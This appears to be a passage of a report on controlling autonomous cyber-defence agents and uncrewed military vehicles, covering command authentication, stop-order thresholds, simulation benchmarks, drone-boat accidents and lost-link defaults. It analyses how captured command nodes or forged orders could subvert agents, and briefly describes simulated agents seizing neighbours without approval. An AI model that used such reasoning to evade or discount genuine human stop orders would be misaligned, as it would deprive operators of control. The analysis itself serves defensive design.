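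Peer reputation, in which agents score one another's behaviour, needs no security chip and can expose an agent that malware took over after start-up. However, if the malware stays inactive at first, the agent keeps a good score until the attack begins. An enemy can also ruin a healthy agent's score by corrupting its messages. If a platform has been out of contact for hours, its peers have no recent behaviour to score.

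### When the enemy controls the command node

None of these checks helps much if the enemy has taken over the command node and can sign orders with its keys. Suppose the agent puts the chance of this at 1 per cent. A genuine node tells the agent to switch itself off on one mission in 1,000, while a node under enemy control does so on one mission in two. If that order arrives with a valid signature, the probability that the enemy controls the node is

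(0.01 × 0.5) / (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.001) ≈ 83%.

If the order is instead to quarantine a known virus, and both nodes would send it equally often, the probability stays at 1 per cent. The signature doesn't change either figure, because both nodes can produce it. It only rules out senders who don't have the key. The evidence comes from the content of the order and how rarely an honest commander would give it.

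An agent should not reject every unusual order on these grounds, because genuine emergencies also produce unusual orders. It could ask a second command node to confirm the order, provided the two nodes do not share computers or keys. It could also ask other platforms what orders they received, since an order to forty vehicles to switch off their defences at once is more suspicious than an order to one. But in the AICA design, the command node can make agents undiscoverable to one another during a severe attack. This protects them from malware that searches for agents, but it would also let an enemy in control of the command node prevent the comparison.

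Designers can limit what an enemy can do with a captured command node by giving the node fewer powers. The most dangerous power is updating the agent's software, because whoever can replace the software can remove every other safeguard. If updates need a separate key that never leaves a software depot, an enemy at the node can misuse the agent but not rewrite it. However, operators at the node also cannot repair a faulty agent during a mission.

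### Whether a stop order should need less proof

It seems natural to demand less proof for an order to stop than for one that widens an agent's permissions. An aircraft that obeys a false order to cease fire misses some targets, but obeying a false order to attack may kill people.

Let *g* be the probability that a stop order is genuine, *S* the harm of ignoring it if it is, and *F* the harm of obeying it if it is false. By the same reasoning as for removing a suspect program, the agent should obey when

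*g* > *F* / (*F* + *S*).

How much proof an agent needs before obeying an order should depend on what the order does to the whole platform, much more than on whether it is phrased as a restriction. If ignoring a genuine order to cease fire would be ten times as harmful as obeying a false one, the agent should obey even if it is only about 9 per cent sure the order is genuine. An order to switch off the cyber-defence agent while malware is attacking the steering is also a stop order, but obeying it gives the malware more freedom. Obeying a false order might then be ten times as harmful as ignoring a genuine one, which raises the threshold to about 91 per cent.

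In combat, a stop order still needs a signature, even with a threshold of 9 per cent. If the aircraft obeyed unsigned orders, the enemy would soon learn to send false ones. If the enemy sent one on every mission, and genuine orders to cease fire came on one mission in 100, only about 1 per cent of the orders would be genuine, which is well below the threshold. Designers can relax other requirements, such as by letting more people give the order, asking for one approval instead of two, or accepting a key that expired the day before.

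The requirements in this table are invented for illustration:

| Order | What happens if the order is false | Least proof required |
|---|---|---|
| Cease fire | The aircraft misses targets | One signature from any listed operator |
| Switch off the cyber-defence agent | Malware can spread unopposed | Two operators at different command nodes |
| Let the agent delete flight software | A false alarm can bring down the aircraft | Two operators at different command nodes, and an expiry time |
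| Replace the agent's software | The enemy controls the agent | A separate update key, and a technician at the aircraft |

Strict checks on orders can block a legitimate stop. An operator trying to halt a malfunctioning weapon may fail them because a radio is damaged, a clock has drifted or a colleague whose approval is required has been killed. One compromise is to accept weak proof of authority for a short pause and require strong proof for a lasting stop. For example, an armed aircraft might hold its fire for 60 seconds after a doubtful order while it asks for confirmation. It would need a limit on repeated pauses, or the enemy could resend the order every minute and keep it from firing for the whole battle.

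The proof an agent needs before it obeys an order to restart should be decided separately from the proof it needs to stop. If weak proof is enough for both, an enemy can cancel a genuine stop by forging an order that restores the agent's permission to fire. If restarting needs much stronger proof, an enemy who gets one false stop order accepted can keep the weapon out of action until someone who can provide that proof is available. The second risk is usually preferable for weapons, but it may not be for a cyber-defence agent, which could instead resume automatically when the pause ends.

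### Two approvals and nuclear locks

US nuclear forces have long used a two-person rule, under which nobody may work alone on a nuclear weapon. Kang and colleagues apply the same idea to software by requiring two approvals for a cyber-defence agent's most sensitive actions.

Suppose the enemy has a 2 per cent chance of holding each operator's key, and each operator can be reached 90 per cent of the time. If these chances are independent and an order needs both operators, the enemy has a 0.04 per cent chance of being able to forge it, and a genuine order gets through 81 per cent of the time. If either operator is enough, the enemy's chance rises to about 4 per cent, and a genuine order gets through 99 per cent of the time. It therefore makes sense to require both operators for an order to widen permissions, but only one for an order to cease fire.

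Requiring two approvals adds little protection if the same attack or error can affect both. An enemy who controls the command node where both operators work can probably supply both signatures. Two honest operators looking at the same false display may both approve the wrong order.

A permissive action link is a coded lock on a nuclear weapon. An article on limited nuclear strikes in War on the Rocks describes it as one of the first barriers to unauthorised use, because the warhead will not arm without the correct code. According to the US Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*, a nuclear weapon must always detonate on its intended target when the president authorises it, and never in any other circumstances. The lock helps meet the second requirement.

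Agents need a similar pair of guarantees, but a lock that stays shut without a code suits nuclear weapons better than it suits most agents. A warhead should almost always be inactive, whereas an agent doing cyber-defence has to work all the time. The lock is better suited to controlling single permissions, such as permission to fire or to overwrite flight software. Even then, it has the same weakness as a signature, because anyone who has the code can open it.

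A War on the Rocks article argues that no command system can reconcile the flexibility that war requires with tight control over nuclear weapons. Commanders face a milder version of this problem when they send out a platform that may lose its link. If they unlock a permission before take-off and the link then fails, they can't withdraw it. If they leave it locked, the agent may never receive the code to unlock it.

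Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* describes US military tests of the chain of command, which measure the probability that crews will receive a valid order and take every step needed to carry it out. A unit with autonomous platforms could run exercises under jamming and record how often a genuine stop order arrives, passes the checks and takes effect. It would also need to know how often a forged stop order passes the checks and takes effect.

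### US Navy drone-boat trials in 2025

Press accounts of three US Navy trials in 2025 show that an uncrewed boat can be dangerous when it rejects an order, when it accepts one and when it stops. The boats ran vehicle-control software. None of the accounts suggests an enemy was involved.

In May 2025, the Navy tried to launch 30 drone boats that used Lattice, software made by the US company Anduril. The Wall Street Journal's *‘We Do Fail … a Lot’* (2025), as excerpted in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown*, reported that the boats rejected their inputs and automatically idled, which left them dead in the water and a potential hazard to other vessels. Personnel towed boats to shore until nine the next morning. In a follow-up report, four sailors warned of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" if nobody corrected the software configuration. The Navy said it had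 handled the exercise safely.

The number of boats that idled is uncertain. The excerpt seems to imply that all 30 did, while The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches* gives the Journal's figure as over a dozen. According to Chomsky's summary in *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*, Anduril replied that several boats had needed a tow because of a software fault, which the company fixed before testing resumed. It argued that large exercises combine systems built on different assumptions and are the right place to find such faults. In a blog post quoted by The Daily Upside, the company also said the reported failures were a "tiny fraction" of thousands of tests. An Anduril spokesperson called other test failures "isolated examples" in a statement to Reuters.

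None of these accounts specifies which inputs the boats rejected or why. The inputs may have failed a security check, or the boats may have been unable to carry them out. The sailors' reference to the configuration suggests a fault in the settings but doesn't confirm it. An agent that gave a reason for every refusal, as Kott and colleagues propose, might have shortened the work that night.

On 23 June, a drone boat capsized the support boat that was towing it out of Channel Islands Harbor in California, throwing the captain into the water. The Navy told the defence news site DefenseScoop that the drone had received an "inadvertent command" that turned on its engine (*Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*). The Navy did not answer when asked whether a person or a technical fault had caused the command.

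Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, quoted in Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn't supposed to be enabled until the boats were* (2026), gives a fuller account. An operator on the dock had mistakenly sent a message that unlocked the drone boat's autonomous mode. In that mode the drone had to stay 80 metres from every other object, which it could not do while tied to the towboat. It sped up, slowed down and swerved until the towboat capsized, then turned back towards it. Another captain put his own boat between the drone and the man in the water. L3Harris, which made the autonomy software, replied that the operator did not work for the company and that its software had proved it could control a mix of uncrewed craft.

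Reuters journalist David Jeans reported that a person with direct knowledge blamed a combination of human error and software failures, including poor communication between the boat's own systems and the external autonomy software. BlackSea, which built the boat, declined to comment, and L3Harris said it stood behind the safety of its product.

If Manson's account is right, a signature would not have prevented the accident, because the message came from a real operator. One person's mistaken order was also enough to widen the boat's permissions. Afterwards, the boats got a physical button to block such accidental commands and a prominent display of their current mode. A button works well in harbour, where someone can reach it, but it cannot authorise a change once the boat is far out at sea. The towboat's captain, who was closest to the danger, could not take control of the drone. A stop control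 that works only at close range would have helped him, and would expose the boat to far fewer enemies than a stop order sent by long-range radio.

In the third trial, in July, one drone boat stalled and another ran into it. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) describes footage of the first boat adrift as the second approaches at high speed, hits a wave and rides up. According to Jeans, officials were trying to fix a software fault when the boats collided and the moving one vaulted over the other's deck. Saronic had built one of the boats and BlackSea the other. The Navy and both companies declined to comment. Jeans reported that the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit later paused a contract with L3Harris worth nearly $20 million, which L3Harris declined to discuss.

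Autonomous boats commonly idle when they receive no order they can accept. This is often sensible in open water, but among other fast boats it can cause a collision, so a boat that refuses an order and stops should at least warn nearby vessels.

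## What trials of cyber-defence agents have shown

Most evidence on how well cyber-defence agents work comes from simulators. Few trials have put such an agent on a real platform, and even fewer have measured what happens when the agent asks a person for a decision or a person overrides it.

### The first AICA prototype

Theron and colleagues had planned to build and test a basic version of AICA by 2019. An international working group built the first prototype, AICAproto21, in 2021. *Case Study A* (Blakely, Horsthemke and colleagues, 2023) reports that the prototype could take a defensive action against an attack that had already been pointed out to it. The group concentrated on the software framework and tried few scenarios. It left knowledge representation and automated reasoning for later, so the prototype lacked the parts an agent would need to work out which response suits the mission.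 The demonstration was self-contained and gives no evidence of how the agent would behave over a poor link or with a command node.

The group built the prototype from open-source programs in containers, sealed packages that run on many kinds of computer. This design made the prototype easy to extend, but running several containers at once may overload the small computer in a drone or weapon. Blakely and colleagues leave open whether a single purpose-built program would save enough computing power to justify the work of writing it.

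### Eighteen drones with infected firmware

Most performance figures come from the CAGE Challenges, a series of public competitions run on a simulator called CybORG. *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (2023) explains that in the first two challenges, one agent defended a small office network. Many entrants used reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical score. The winner of the first challenge, described in *Autonomous Network Defence using Reinforcement Learning* (2024), lost at most 8.09 points on average in 100 steps against two scripted attackers. It would have lost 10 points in a single step if an operational server had been compromised. In the second challenge, some defensive actions did not work as intended, and the defender could not see some intrusions. *CybORG++* (2024) concludes that these bugs probably influenced the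 strategies that agents learned.

The third challenge is closer to the problem of an isolated platform. Eighteen drones provide a radio network for people on the ground, and all of them carry malware that someone planted during manufacture. Each drone has its own defensive agent, which sees little beyond its neighbours and can broadcast only 16 bits per step. No operator or command node takes part. The defence loses a point for every message that fails to arrive or that the malware intercepts. The worst possible score is −9,000, so the score also gives the approximate share of messages lost. Hicks, Mavroudis and colleagues (2023), in *Canaries and Whistles*, averaged these results over 1,000 runs:

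| Defence | Average score | Messages lost |
|---|---|---|
| Malware switched off | −355 | 4% |
| None | −8,292 | 92% |
| Each drone only removes intruders from itself | −7,397 | 82% |
| Learned agents that send no messages | −7,618 | 85% |
| Learned agents that send messages | −6,745 | 75% |
| Hand-written rules | −1,578 | 18% |
| Seven hand-written agents and eleven learned ones | −1,488 | 17% |

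The hand-written agents use a simple protocol in which every healthy drone broadcasts its identity number at each step. If a drone stops broadcasting, its neighbours treat it as taken over by malware, warn the others, and block its traffic or retake control of it. The learned agents did well only after Hicks and colleagues trained them in teams with hand-written ones and gave them better information about their neighbours.

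Drones in this simulation routinely retake control of their neighbours without approval, an action that resembles what Blue-17 did to Blue-23. The simulation makes this look safer than it is. A mistaken takeover cannot crash a drone because a separate program moves them, and the scoring counts only lost messages as harm. Jamming or radio silence could also make healthy drones look infected. Hicks and colleagues expect real attackers to use the protocol against the defenders, but the simulated malware does not do this.

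In *Learning to Communicate in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (2025), agents in CybORG learn what binary messages to send each other while they learn to defend the network. Because the agents learn this protocol instead of using one that people wrote, an operator who wanted to monitor them would first have to work out what their messages mean.

### A changing mission and uncertain rankings

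Defence laboratories in Australia, the United States, Britain and Canada took part in the fourth challenge, which Kiely, Ahiskali and colleagues present in *Exploring the Efficacy of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defence*. Several agents each defend part of a larger network and can exchange only very short messages. The number of computers varies from run to run. The mission has three phases. Each phase changes which parts of the network can communicate, according to *Evolutionary and Coevolutionary Multi-Agent Design Choices and Dynamics* (2025). Priority also passes from one deployed network to another, and the agents receive no new orders from a person when it does.

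Defenders that used hand-written rules did well again. KEEP, a learned defender, came fifth, and *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) describes it as the best entry that did not rely on such rules. The published scores are −193.68 for KEEP and −129.53 for H-MARL Expert, another learned defender, where zero would mean no losses.

Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026), in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, reran both defenders and got scores similar to the originals, −191.34 and −131.34. They found that about four-fifths of the gap between the two comes from a one-point penalty each time a defender restores a computer from a clean copy, which the challenge's published scoring tables omit. The penalty is reasonable, since nobody can use a computer while it is being restored, but H-MARL's lead is weaker evidence of better protection from intruders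 than it appears.

Chance also affects the rankings. KEEP's average over 100 runs has a standard error of about 6.3 points, which is larger than the 4.65 points between the first and second entries on the leaderboard. When Rice and colleagues repaired faults in KEEP's training program and retrained it from three random starting points, the scores ranged from about −317 to −190. A military buyer would therefore need to test the exact copy of the agent it meant to install.

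### A supervisor whose orders disappeared

Rice and colleagues built their test equipment to measure what a human supervisor adds to a learned defender. So far they have used a scripted supervisor in place of a human. The script has exact information about which computers are compromised and orders the responsible agent to restore them. It can send each agent one order every 32 steps.

The simulator discards any order that arrives while an agent is still carrying out an earlier action. It gives no error message and still charges a point for the discarded order, and the challenge's log records only that the agent was inactive. For the first month the researchers did not take this into account. They then compared a supervisor that sends orders at once with one that waits until the agent is free, using a harsher attacker than the challenge's own:

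| | KEEP | H-MARL |
|---|---|---|
| Orders carried out, if sent at once | 60.5% | 35.8% |
| Orders carried out, if the supervisor waits | 99.0% | 98.9% |
| Extra losses recovered, if sent at once | 48.7% | 14.0% |
| Extra losses recovered, if the supervisor waits | 67.3% | 58.7% |

"Extra losses" are the losses that the harsher attacker adds. The researchers had concluded from the first set of results that H-MARL's design made it harder to direct than KEEP, but much of the difference arose because H-MARL was busy more often.

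Against the challenge's ordinary attacker, even perfect information helped little. The supervisor that waited improved KEEP's score by 12.5 points and H-MARL's by 3.3, though H-MARL's gain could easily be due to chance. The supervisor that sent orders immediately made H-MARL's score 24.3 points worse, because the penalties for its orders exceeded their benefit.

An operator in the same position would believe that the agent had obeyed, and the order would not appear in the log. The "will do" or "cannot do" reply that Kott and colleagues propose would have exposed the fault immediately. Another remedy is to store the order until the agent is free. For KEEP, this worked about as well in the test as waiting, and for H-MARL it worked slightly worse.

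Of the CAGE work described here, this experiment comes closest to measuring an override, but it leaves out most of what makes overriding difficult. The script responds instantly, never loses its link and always identifies the infected computers correctly. It also lacks a human operator's knowledge of the mission. Researchers could make the test more realistic by delaying some orders and dropping others, which would show how poor a link can get before supervision stops helping. They would also need to let the agents ask questions, because agents in this experiment never decide to escalate.

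### Attackers that change their methods

The harsher attacker is only a script that focuses more on computers it already controls and on actions that disrupt the mission. That was enough to increase both defenders' losses about sixfold, to scores of −1,116 for KEEP and −843 for H-MARL.

*No One Architecture Fits All* (2026) tests attackers trained by reinforcement learning. One of them disrupted the network in more than 60 per cent of 200 runs against H-MARL, which the paper calls the strongest published defender for the fourth challenge. A defender's good score against the standard attacker is therefore weak evidence of how it would perform against an enemy who can practise.

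An enemy could practise on captured equipment. Madsen, Grov and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring reinforcement learning for incident response in autonomous military vehicles*, note that a Moscow research centre offered a reward for capturing a THeMIS, an uncrewed ground vehicle that Ukraine uses. They chose the same type of vehicle for their trial.

### Tests on vehicles

Madsen and colleagues, most of them at the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, wanted an agent that could protect a vehicle with no link to an operator. In the simplest version, an attack switches the brake, the generator or the high-voltage system on or off, and the agent has to reverse the change so that the vehicle can reach its destination in time. The agent gains points while the vehicle is moving. It loses 10 points if it interferes with a vehicle that is driving normally, which is a crude way of making it weigh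 the harm of acting wrongly.

Researchers trained two kinds of agent in a simple simulator, where a trip needed 800 steps and the limit was 1,800. With a 10 per cent chance of attack, the better agent used 1,587 steps on average. With more components to protect, it averaged 1,742, close to the limit. Each average comes from only three test runs.

The researchers then tested the agents on a real THeMIS for two days, spending the first mainly on debugging. The agents' commands changed the vehicle's state, but it alternated abruptly between accelerating and braking. Attacks and responses came faster than the tracks could follow, which had not happened in simulation. The team did not measure how far the agents achieved the mission on the real vehicle, so the trial shows that software trained in a simulator can operate real equipment but provides little evidence of how well it protects that equipment.

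The trial also assumed that something else had detected every attack correctly, so it did not test how the agent copes with false alarms. Madsen and colleagues warn, for example, that if a flickering light seems to be leaking data, shutting down the computer that controls it could disable other parts and crash the vehicle.

The US Army Research Laboratory has worked on how to measure the damage. Ellis, Parker and colleagues (2023), in *An Experimentation Infrastructure for Quantitative Measurements of Cyber Resilience*, connected a simulated military vehicle to real car-control hardware from Toyota. They define functionality, *F*(*t*), as the rate at which the vehicle is accomplishing its mission at time *t*. Its resilience over a mission from *t*₀ to *T* is the average:

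*R* = 1/(*T* − *t*₀) × ∫ *F*(*t*) d*t*.

Malware reduces *F* and the vehicle's defences restore it. If *F*ₙ is normal functionality, *M* the strength of the malware and *B* the strength of the defences, then

d*F*/d*t* = (*F*ₙ − *F*)*B* − *F* *M*.

If the strength of the defences (*B*) and of the malware (*M*) stays constant, the vehicle's functionality settles at *F*ₙ*B*/(*B* + *M*), where *F*ₙ is its normal level. Defences three times as strong as the malware would therefore keep the vehicle at 75 per cent of normal functionality.

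In one example, simulated malware keeps the engine's cooling fan running, which cuts the torque available to the wheels by about a quarter. The defence detects the abnormal temperature, waits to confirm that it persists, and then reinstalls the fan controller's software, which takes the controller offline for 20 seconds. In two runs with attacks at different times, fuel efficiency fell by 10.76 and 11.42 per cent over the affected part of the trip.

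No operator took part in these runs. Researchers could still use *R* to measure how much an operator helps if they repeated a mission with a good link, a slow link and no link, and compared the results. *R* would also reflect the harm from waiting for a person and from taking a working component offline by mistake.

### National programmes

Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory funded the Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence (ARCD) programme. According to Frazer-Nash (2025), the consultancy that led the work on agents, the programme's goal was "Full Auto" cyber defence for military platforms. By 2024 it had completed about twenty projects on its more mature concepts. In one, a learned agent did better in about half the cases than rules written with the help of an expert who had more than ten years' experience. In another, agents defended a simulation of a ship's propulsion and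 cooling systems and won more than 95 per cent of the time, even when they received only three-quarters of the alerts. The researchers acknowledged that future projects would need to account for false alerts, and that their agents had defended networks of only about twenty computers.

One ARCD project did include a human role. Its agent provides an initial response to a cyber-attack, either containing the threat itself or recommending a step to an operator without specialist training. The team tested it on physical equipment against a real cyber-attack and judged its actions comparable to a human defender's. They gave no figures for how often operators accepted the advice, rejected it or corrected a mistake.

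In May, Frazer-Nash (2025) announced what it called a world-first demonstration of autonomous cyber defence in a representative military industrial system. QinetiQ's *Rising cyber threats and workforce gaps* describes a six-phase process, developed within ARCD, for testing whether an agent is safe and fit for purpose. The follow-on project puts more emphasis on people. According to Frazer-Nash's *New contract award to extend UK Defence Cyber research* (2025), it will spend two years on giving human users, or future human-AI teams, a better picture of what is happening on their networks.

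DARPA ran a related US programme, Cyber Agents for Security Testing and Learning Environments (CASTLE), from 2022 to 2025. It aimed to train defensive agents in realistic simulated networks.

### Language models and 17 human teams

Agents based on language models can read orders and reports, so they might plan a defence as well as carry it out. Sarjakivi and Moilanen, in *Evaluation of AI Agent Accelerated Cyber Operations Planning*, tested this with material from Locked Shields 2025, a NATO exercise in which 17 teams defended a fictional country's military systems and infrastructure. They gave five agent designs the scenario and the operation order, and tested each design with three models, including OpenAI's GPT-5. They ran each combination three times and kept the best answer.

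Three experts who had led national teams in the exercise scored the plans. The best design got 7 out of 10 overall and 80 per cent for whether a team could carry out its plan. With GPT-5, it got full marks for choosing what to defend first. The agents were much worse at staffing, and proposed teams that were on average 85 per cent smaller than the real ones. Smaller teams can succeed, but the most successful human teams were only 23 per cent smaller than average. A fifth design, which revised its plan after a simulated war game, focused on technical details, some of them invented, and no longer included a complete list of what to defend.

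The comparison with humans is indirect. The researchers did not have the human teams' plans, so they reconstructed the teams' main choices from reports written after the exercise. The experts scored only the agents' plans, so the scores can't show whether humans would have done better. No agent defended a network, waited for an answer or received an order to stop. Sarjakivi and Moilanen conclude that AI can speed up planning considerably but that agents are not ready to run defensive operations alone.

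That assessment of the models is out of date. Current models are far more capable than GPT-5, especially at long software tasks, and would probably make things up less often and keep better track of a plan. An agent built on a current model could examine unfamiliar malware and explain its proposal in plain language, which the learned defenders in CybORG were never designed to do. Attackers can use the same models, so tests against a fixed attack script are even less informative.

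The largest models run in data centres, which an isolated platform cannot reach. But gpt-oss-120b, one of the two best performers in the Locked Shields comparison, works offline on dedicated hardware. A ship could plausibly carry such hardware, though a small drone might not have enough power for it.

Sarjakivi and Moilanen suggest that an experienced operator should adjust an agent's autonomy as the situation changes. The right level would depend on how much error and delay are acceptable in a decision, how serious a mistake would be and whether other controls could limit the harm. Nobody can make these adjustments on a platform that has lost its communications link, and the Locked Shields comparison did not test that case.

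## What vehicles and weapons do when contact is lost

A cyber-defence agent that loses its link can often freeze a suspect program and wait. An agent flying an aircraft cannot just wait, because the aircraft has to go somewhere. Without new orders, the agent can only follow the instructions people gave it before take-off. If the aircraft is armed, those instructions must also cover what happens to its weapons.

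### Detecting a lost link

A vehicle infers that it has lost contact by counting missing messages. The ground station sends a short signal, called a heartbeat, at regular intervals. In MAVLink, a messaging standard for small drones, components on radio links typically send one heartbeat a second and treat the other side as disconnected after four or five fail to arrive (*Heartbeat/Connection Protocol*).

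Suppose a vehicle expects one heartbeat signal a second and abandons its mission after missing five in a row. If a poor link loses one heartbeat in five at random, the vehicle will abandon its mission needlessly about once an hour on average. Waiting for ten losses would reduce this to about once in 3,400 hours, but would leave the vehicle without control for five more seconds before it responds. However, a hill or a jammer usually blocks many heartbeats in a row, and then waiting slightly longer prevents few false alarms.

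PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration*, part of the manual for a widely used open-source autopilot, describes two timers. The first measures how long commands have been missing. It has to be short, because a drone under manual control keeps following the last command it received until this timer runs out, and that command may have been a steep turn. The drone then hovers or circles while a second timer runs, so that the operator has a chance to notice and intervene. When the second timer runs out, the drone takes its default action. Manufacturers choose very different limits for different aircraft. DeltaQuad's *Data Link Loss Failsafe Trigger* gives a standard setting of 60 seconds before the aircraft returns. An aircraft flying at 20 metres a second covers 1.2 kilometres in that time.

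A heartbeat can also continue when nobody is in control. MAVSDK's *Heartbeat Watchdog* warns that the MAVSDK software library, which ground stations use to communicate with drones, keeps sending heartbeats even if the program around it has frozen. An optional "deadman timer", off by default, stops the heartbeats unless the program keeps signalling that it is running. This shows only that the software is working, and the operator may still have left the room. A link can also fail in one direction, so that a crew still receives pictures from an aircraft that no longer receives their commands.

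If the command node stops transmitting to hide its position (emission control), every vehicle that monitors contact by counting heartbeat signals will wrongly register a loss of contact. Commanders need to give the vehicles the times of any planned silence in advance.

### Five default actions

*A Technology Survey of Emergency Recovery and Flight Termination Systems for UAS* (Stansbury, Tanis and Wilson, 2009) found that unmanned aircraft that lost contact most commonly flew to a preset place, then circled until the link returned, landed, or let a pilot take over through a second radio link. Fern, in a NASA human-factors paper, similarly describes returning to base as typical, but found that procedures varied substantially between aircraft and missions.

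| Default | Safe when | Fails when |
|---|---|---|
| Hold position | The break is short and the area is clear | Fuel runs low, or the enemy can see the vehicle |
| Return | The vehicle knows where it is and the way back is open | Its position data are false, or its base has moved |
| Land or stop | The ground or water below is empty and in friendly hands | People, traffic or enemy troops are there |
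| Continue the mission | The plan is still valid and navigation is sound | The situation has changed, or the vehicle is off course |
| Destroy itself | Nobody is underneath, and escape or capture would be worse | The trigger was false, or people are underneath |

Holding gives the link time to recover, but an aircraft that only circles will eventually run out of fuel. A U.S. Air Force procedure for the Shadow, a small surveillance aircraft, sends it to a "Lost-Link Holding and Ditch Point". Whoever chose that location had to consider both where the aircraft could wait and where it could come down.

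Returning home works badly if the aircraft has false position data. In December 2011 Iran acquired an American RQ-170 surveillance drone, apparently intact. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Iran hijacked US drone, says Iranian engineer*, an Iranian engineer claimed that false position data had made it land where Iran wanted. US officials blamed a malfunction. One reason they gave, Dawn (2011) reported, was that the drone would have returned to base automatically if it had lost its link. That is a good argument against jamming alone as the cause, but it does little to rule out false position data, because the drone must know its position to return. The Aviationist's *Captured U.S. stealthy drone was hijacked exploiting GPS vulnerability* (2011) says the aircraft would instead have circled until the link returned. The article also questions whether false position data alone could have landed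 the drone with so little damage. The cause remains disputed, but automatic return is vulnerable to false position data whatever happened to this drone.

An aircraft that detects that its position data are unreliable can avoid this trap but still has few good options. Under PX4, a multicopter that loses its position estimate tries to hold its altitude but can drift with the wind. A fixed-wing aircraft circles for a set time and then descends. An enemy who disrupts both the link and satellite navigation can therefore defeat a default response that would have worked if only one had failed.

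Landing or stopping when contact is lost suits controlled areas. Stansbury and colleagues describe draft rules at Fort Carson, a US Army base. A small drone that lost its link in restricted airspace would fly to the middle of that airspace and land, while larger drones would circle at 8,000 feet over a preset point. On a battlefield, the enemy could capture a drone that landed this way. The US Navy's 2025 drone-boat trials showed that stopping is also unsafe in traffic.

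Continuing the mission makes sense for a planned route that needs no further decisions, and PX4 lets users tell a drone to ignore a lost link during such a flight. Long-range attack drones depend on this default, but it also keeps them flying when their navigation is wrong, which puts countries along the route at risk. On 23 March 2026, a Ukrainian drone crashed in Lithuania, probably after Russian electronic warfare pushed it off course during an attack on the oil terminal at Primorsk. Two days later others crashed in Latvia and Estonia, one of them into the chimney of a power station, according to OSW's *The Baltic states respond to incidents involving Ukrainian drones* (2026). In May, drones reached the Rezekne area of Latvia, nearly 50 kilometres from the Russian border. The Latvian defence minister and then the prime minister resigned in the political crisis that followed, according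 to Meduza's *Ukrainian drones keep straying into Baltic and Finnish airspace* (2026). Ukrainian officials apologised and blamed Russian interference, the Daily Herald reported.

Deliberately crashing an aircraft can contain it when nothing else will. Stansbury and colleagues report that the ScanEagle, a small surveillance drone, was designed to circle at a set point after losing its link, but to crash deliberately if it left its mission area. One way to crash an aircraft is to lock its control surfaces so that it spirals down slowly, which keeps the crash site fairly predictable. Whether a deliberate crash is acceptable depends on what is below. *Challenges and Opportunities in UAS Mission and Contingency Management* (Nagarajan, Dauer and Holzapfel, 2026) compares civil cargo missions. A drone serving an offshore wind farm can crash into the sea as a last resort, but one carrying aid into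 a disaster area cannot, because nobody knows which ground is empty and later deliveries may depend on the aircraft.

Planners can vary the default response to a lost link along the route. For the Global Hawk, a large US surveillance aircraft, they prepared separate branches of the flight plan for a lost link, an abandoned landing and other emergencies at every point of the flight, and further branches from those branches. They did this partly so that air traffic controllers would know where the aircraft might go. Nagarajan and colleagues would let the aircraft replan for itself when the link is unreliable, because a fixed rule such as returning home may save the aircraft but lose the mission. Replanning would make the aircraft less predictable, and on a military flight it would also let an enemy who can falsify sensor data influence more of the aircraft's decisions. A reasonable compromise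 is to let the agent choose among routes that people have already approved.

### The Fire Scout near Washington

On 2 August 2010, the US Navy was testing an MQ-8B Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter weighing about 1.4 tonnes, in Maryland. Operators lost contact about 75 minutes after take-off, according to FlightGlobal's *Fire Scout restrictions after lost link* (2010). By default, the helicopter should have returned to the airfield at once and landed, but AVweb's *Helicopter Drone Busts Washington Airspace* quotes a Navy officer as saying that this "did not happen as planned".

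The helicopter instead flew 23 miles north-northwest and entered the restricted airspace around the capital. The operators regained control by switching to another ground control station. DefenceTalk reported that this took 20 minutes and that the helicopter came no closer to Washington than 40 miles. By then, the command responsible for North American air defence was about to send up F-16 fighters. An admiral said the military had not been close to shooting the helicopter down, but that commanders would have had to either let it run out of fuel and hope it crashed in a field, or shoot at it, preferably not over a populated area.

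The Navy blamed a "software anomaly" that allowed the aircraft to depart from its programmed procedures. The Register's *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!* (2010) adds that an "unfortunate user action" reportedly contributed. The Navy restricted how it operated the aircraft and developed a software fix.

The fleet had flown more than 1,000 hours, but a lost-link procedure is tested only when the link is lost or deliberately cut. Even if a fleet had been through 20 such events without a failure, the procedure could still fail up to about 14 per cent of the time, at the 95 per cent confidence level. Testers therefore need to cut the link deliberately, many times and in different phases of flight. A second ground station rescued the flight near Washington, which is a strong reason to have one that doesn't share equipment or software faults with the first.

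### The Reaper over Afghanistan

On 13 September 2009, an American crew lost control of an MQ-9 Reaper on a combat mission over Afghanistan. The aircraft stayed on a course that would take it out of Afghan airspace, so a crewed US aircraft brought it down in a remote area, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Reaper crashes in Afghanistan*. It hit a mountainside, and there were no reports of civilian injuries.

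Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-15E Helped Bring Down Errant MQ-9* (2010) gives more detail, drawn from a New York Times report on military documents released by WikiLeaks. The armed Reaper was heading for Tajikistan. After repeated attempts to regain control failed, an F-15E fired a missile that destroyed the Reaper's engine. The drone's controller then regained control at the last minute and steered it into the mountain. In Smithsonian magazine's *Robot airplane goes AWOL, gets shot down*, a spokesman said the order to fire came only after crews had exhausted every other option.

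The only corrective action on record is the missile fired at the aircraft that morning. The Air Force announced an investigation, but neither its statement nor the magazine's account a year later gave a cause. They also don't explain what the aircraft was set to do by default or why it had not turned back. The Predator, a smaller aircraft by the same manufacturer, was designed to return home when it lost contact, according to Stansbury and colleagues.

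That correction depended on having a fighter within reach and empty land below. A device that ended the flight automatically at the border would have needed neither a fighter nor a link, but a false position reading could have triggered it over a village. In September 2017, a Predator lost its link and disappeared. U.S. Air Force investigators could not determine why the crew never regained contact, and nobody had found the wreckage by the time the investigation ended.

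### When contact returns

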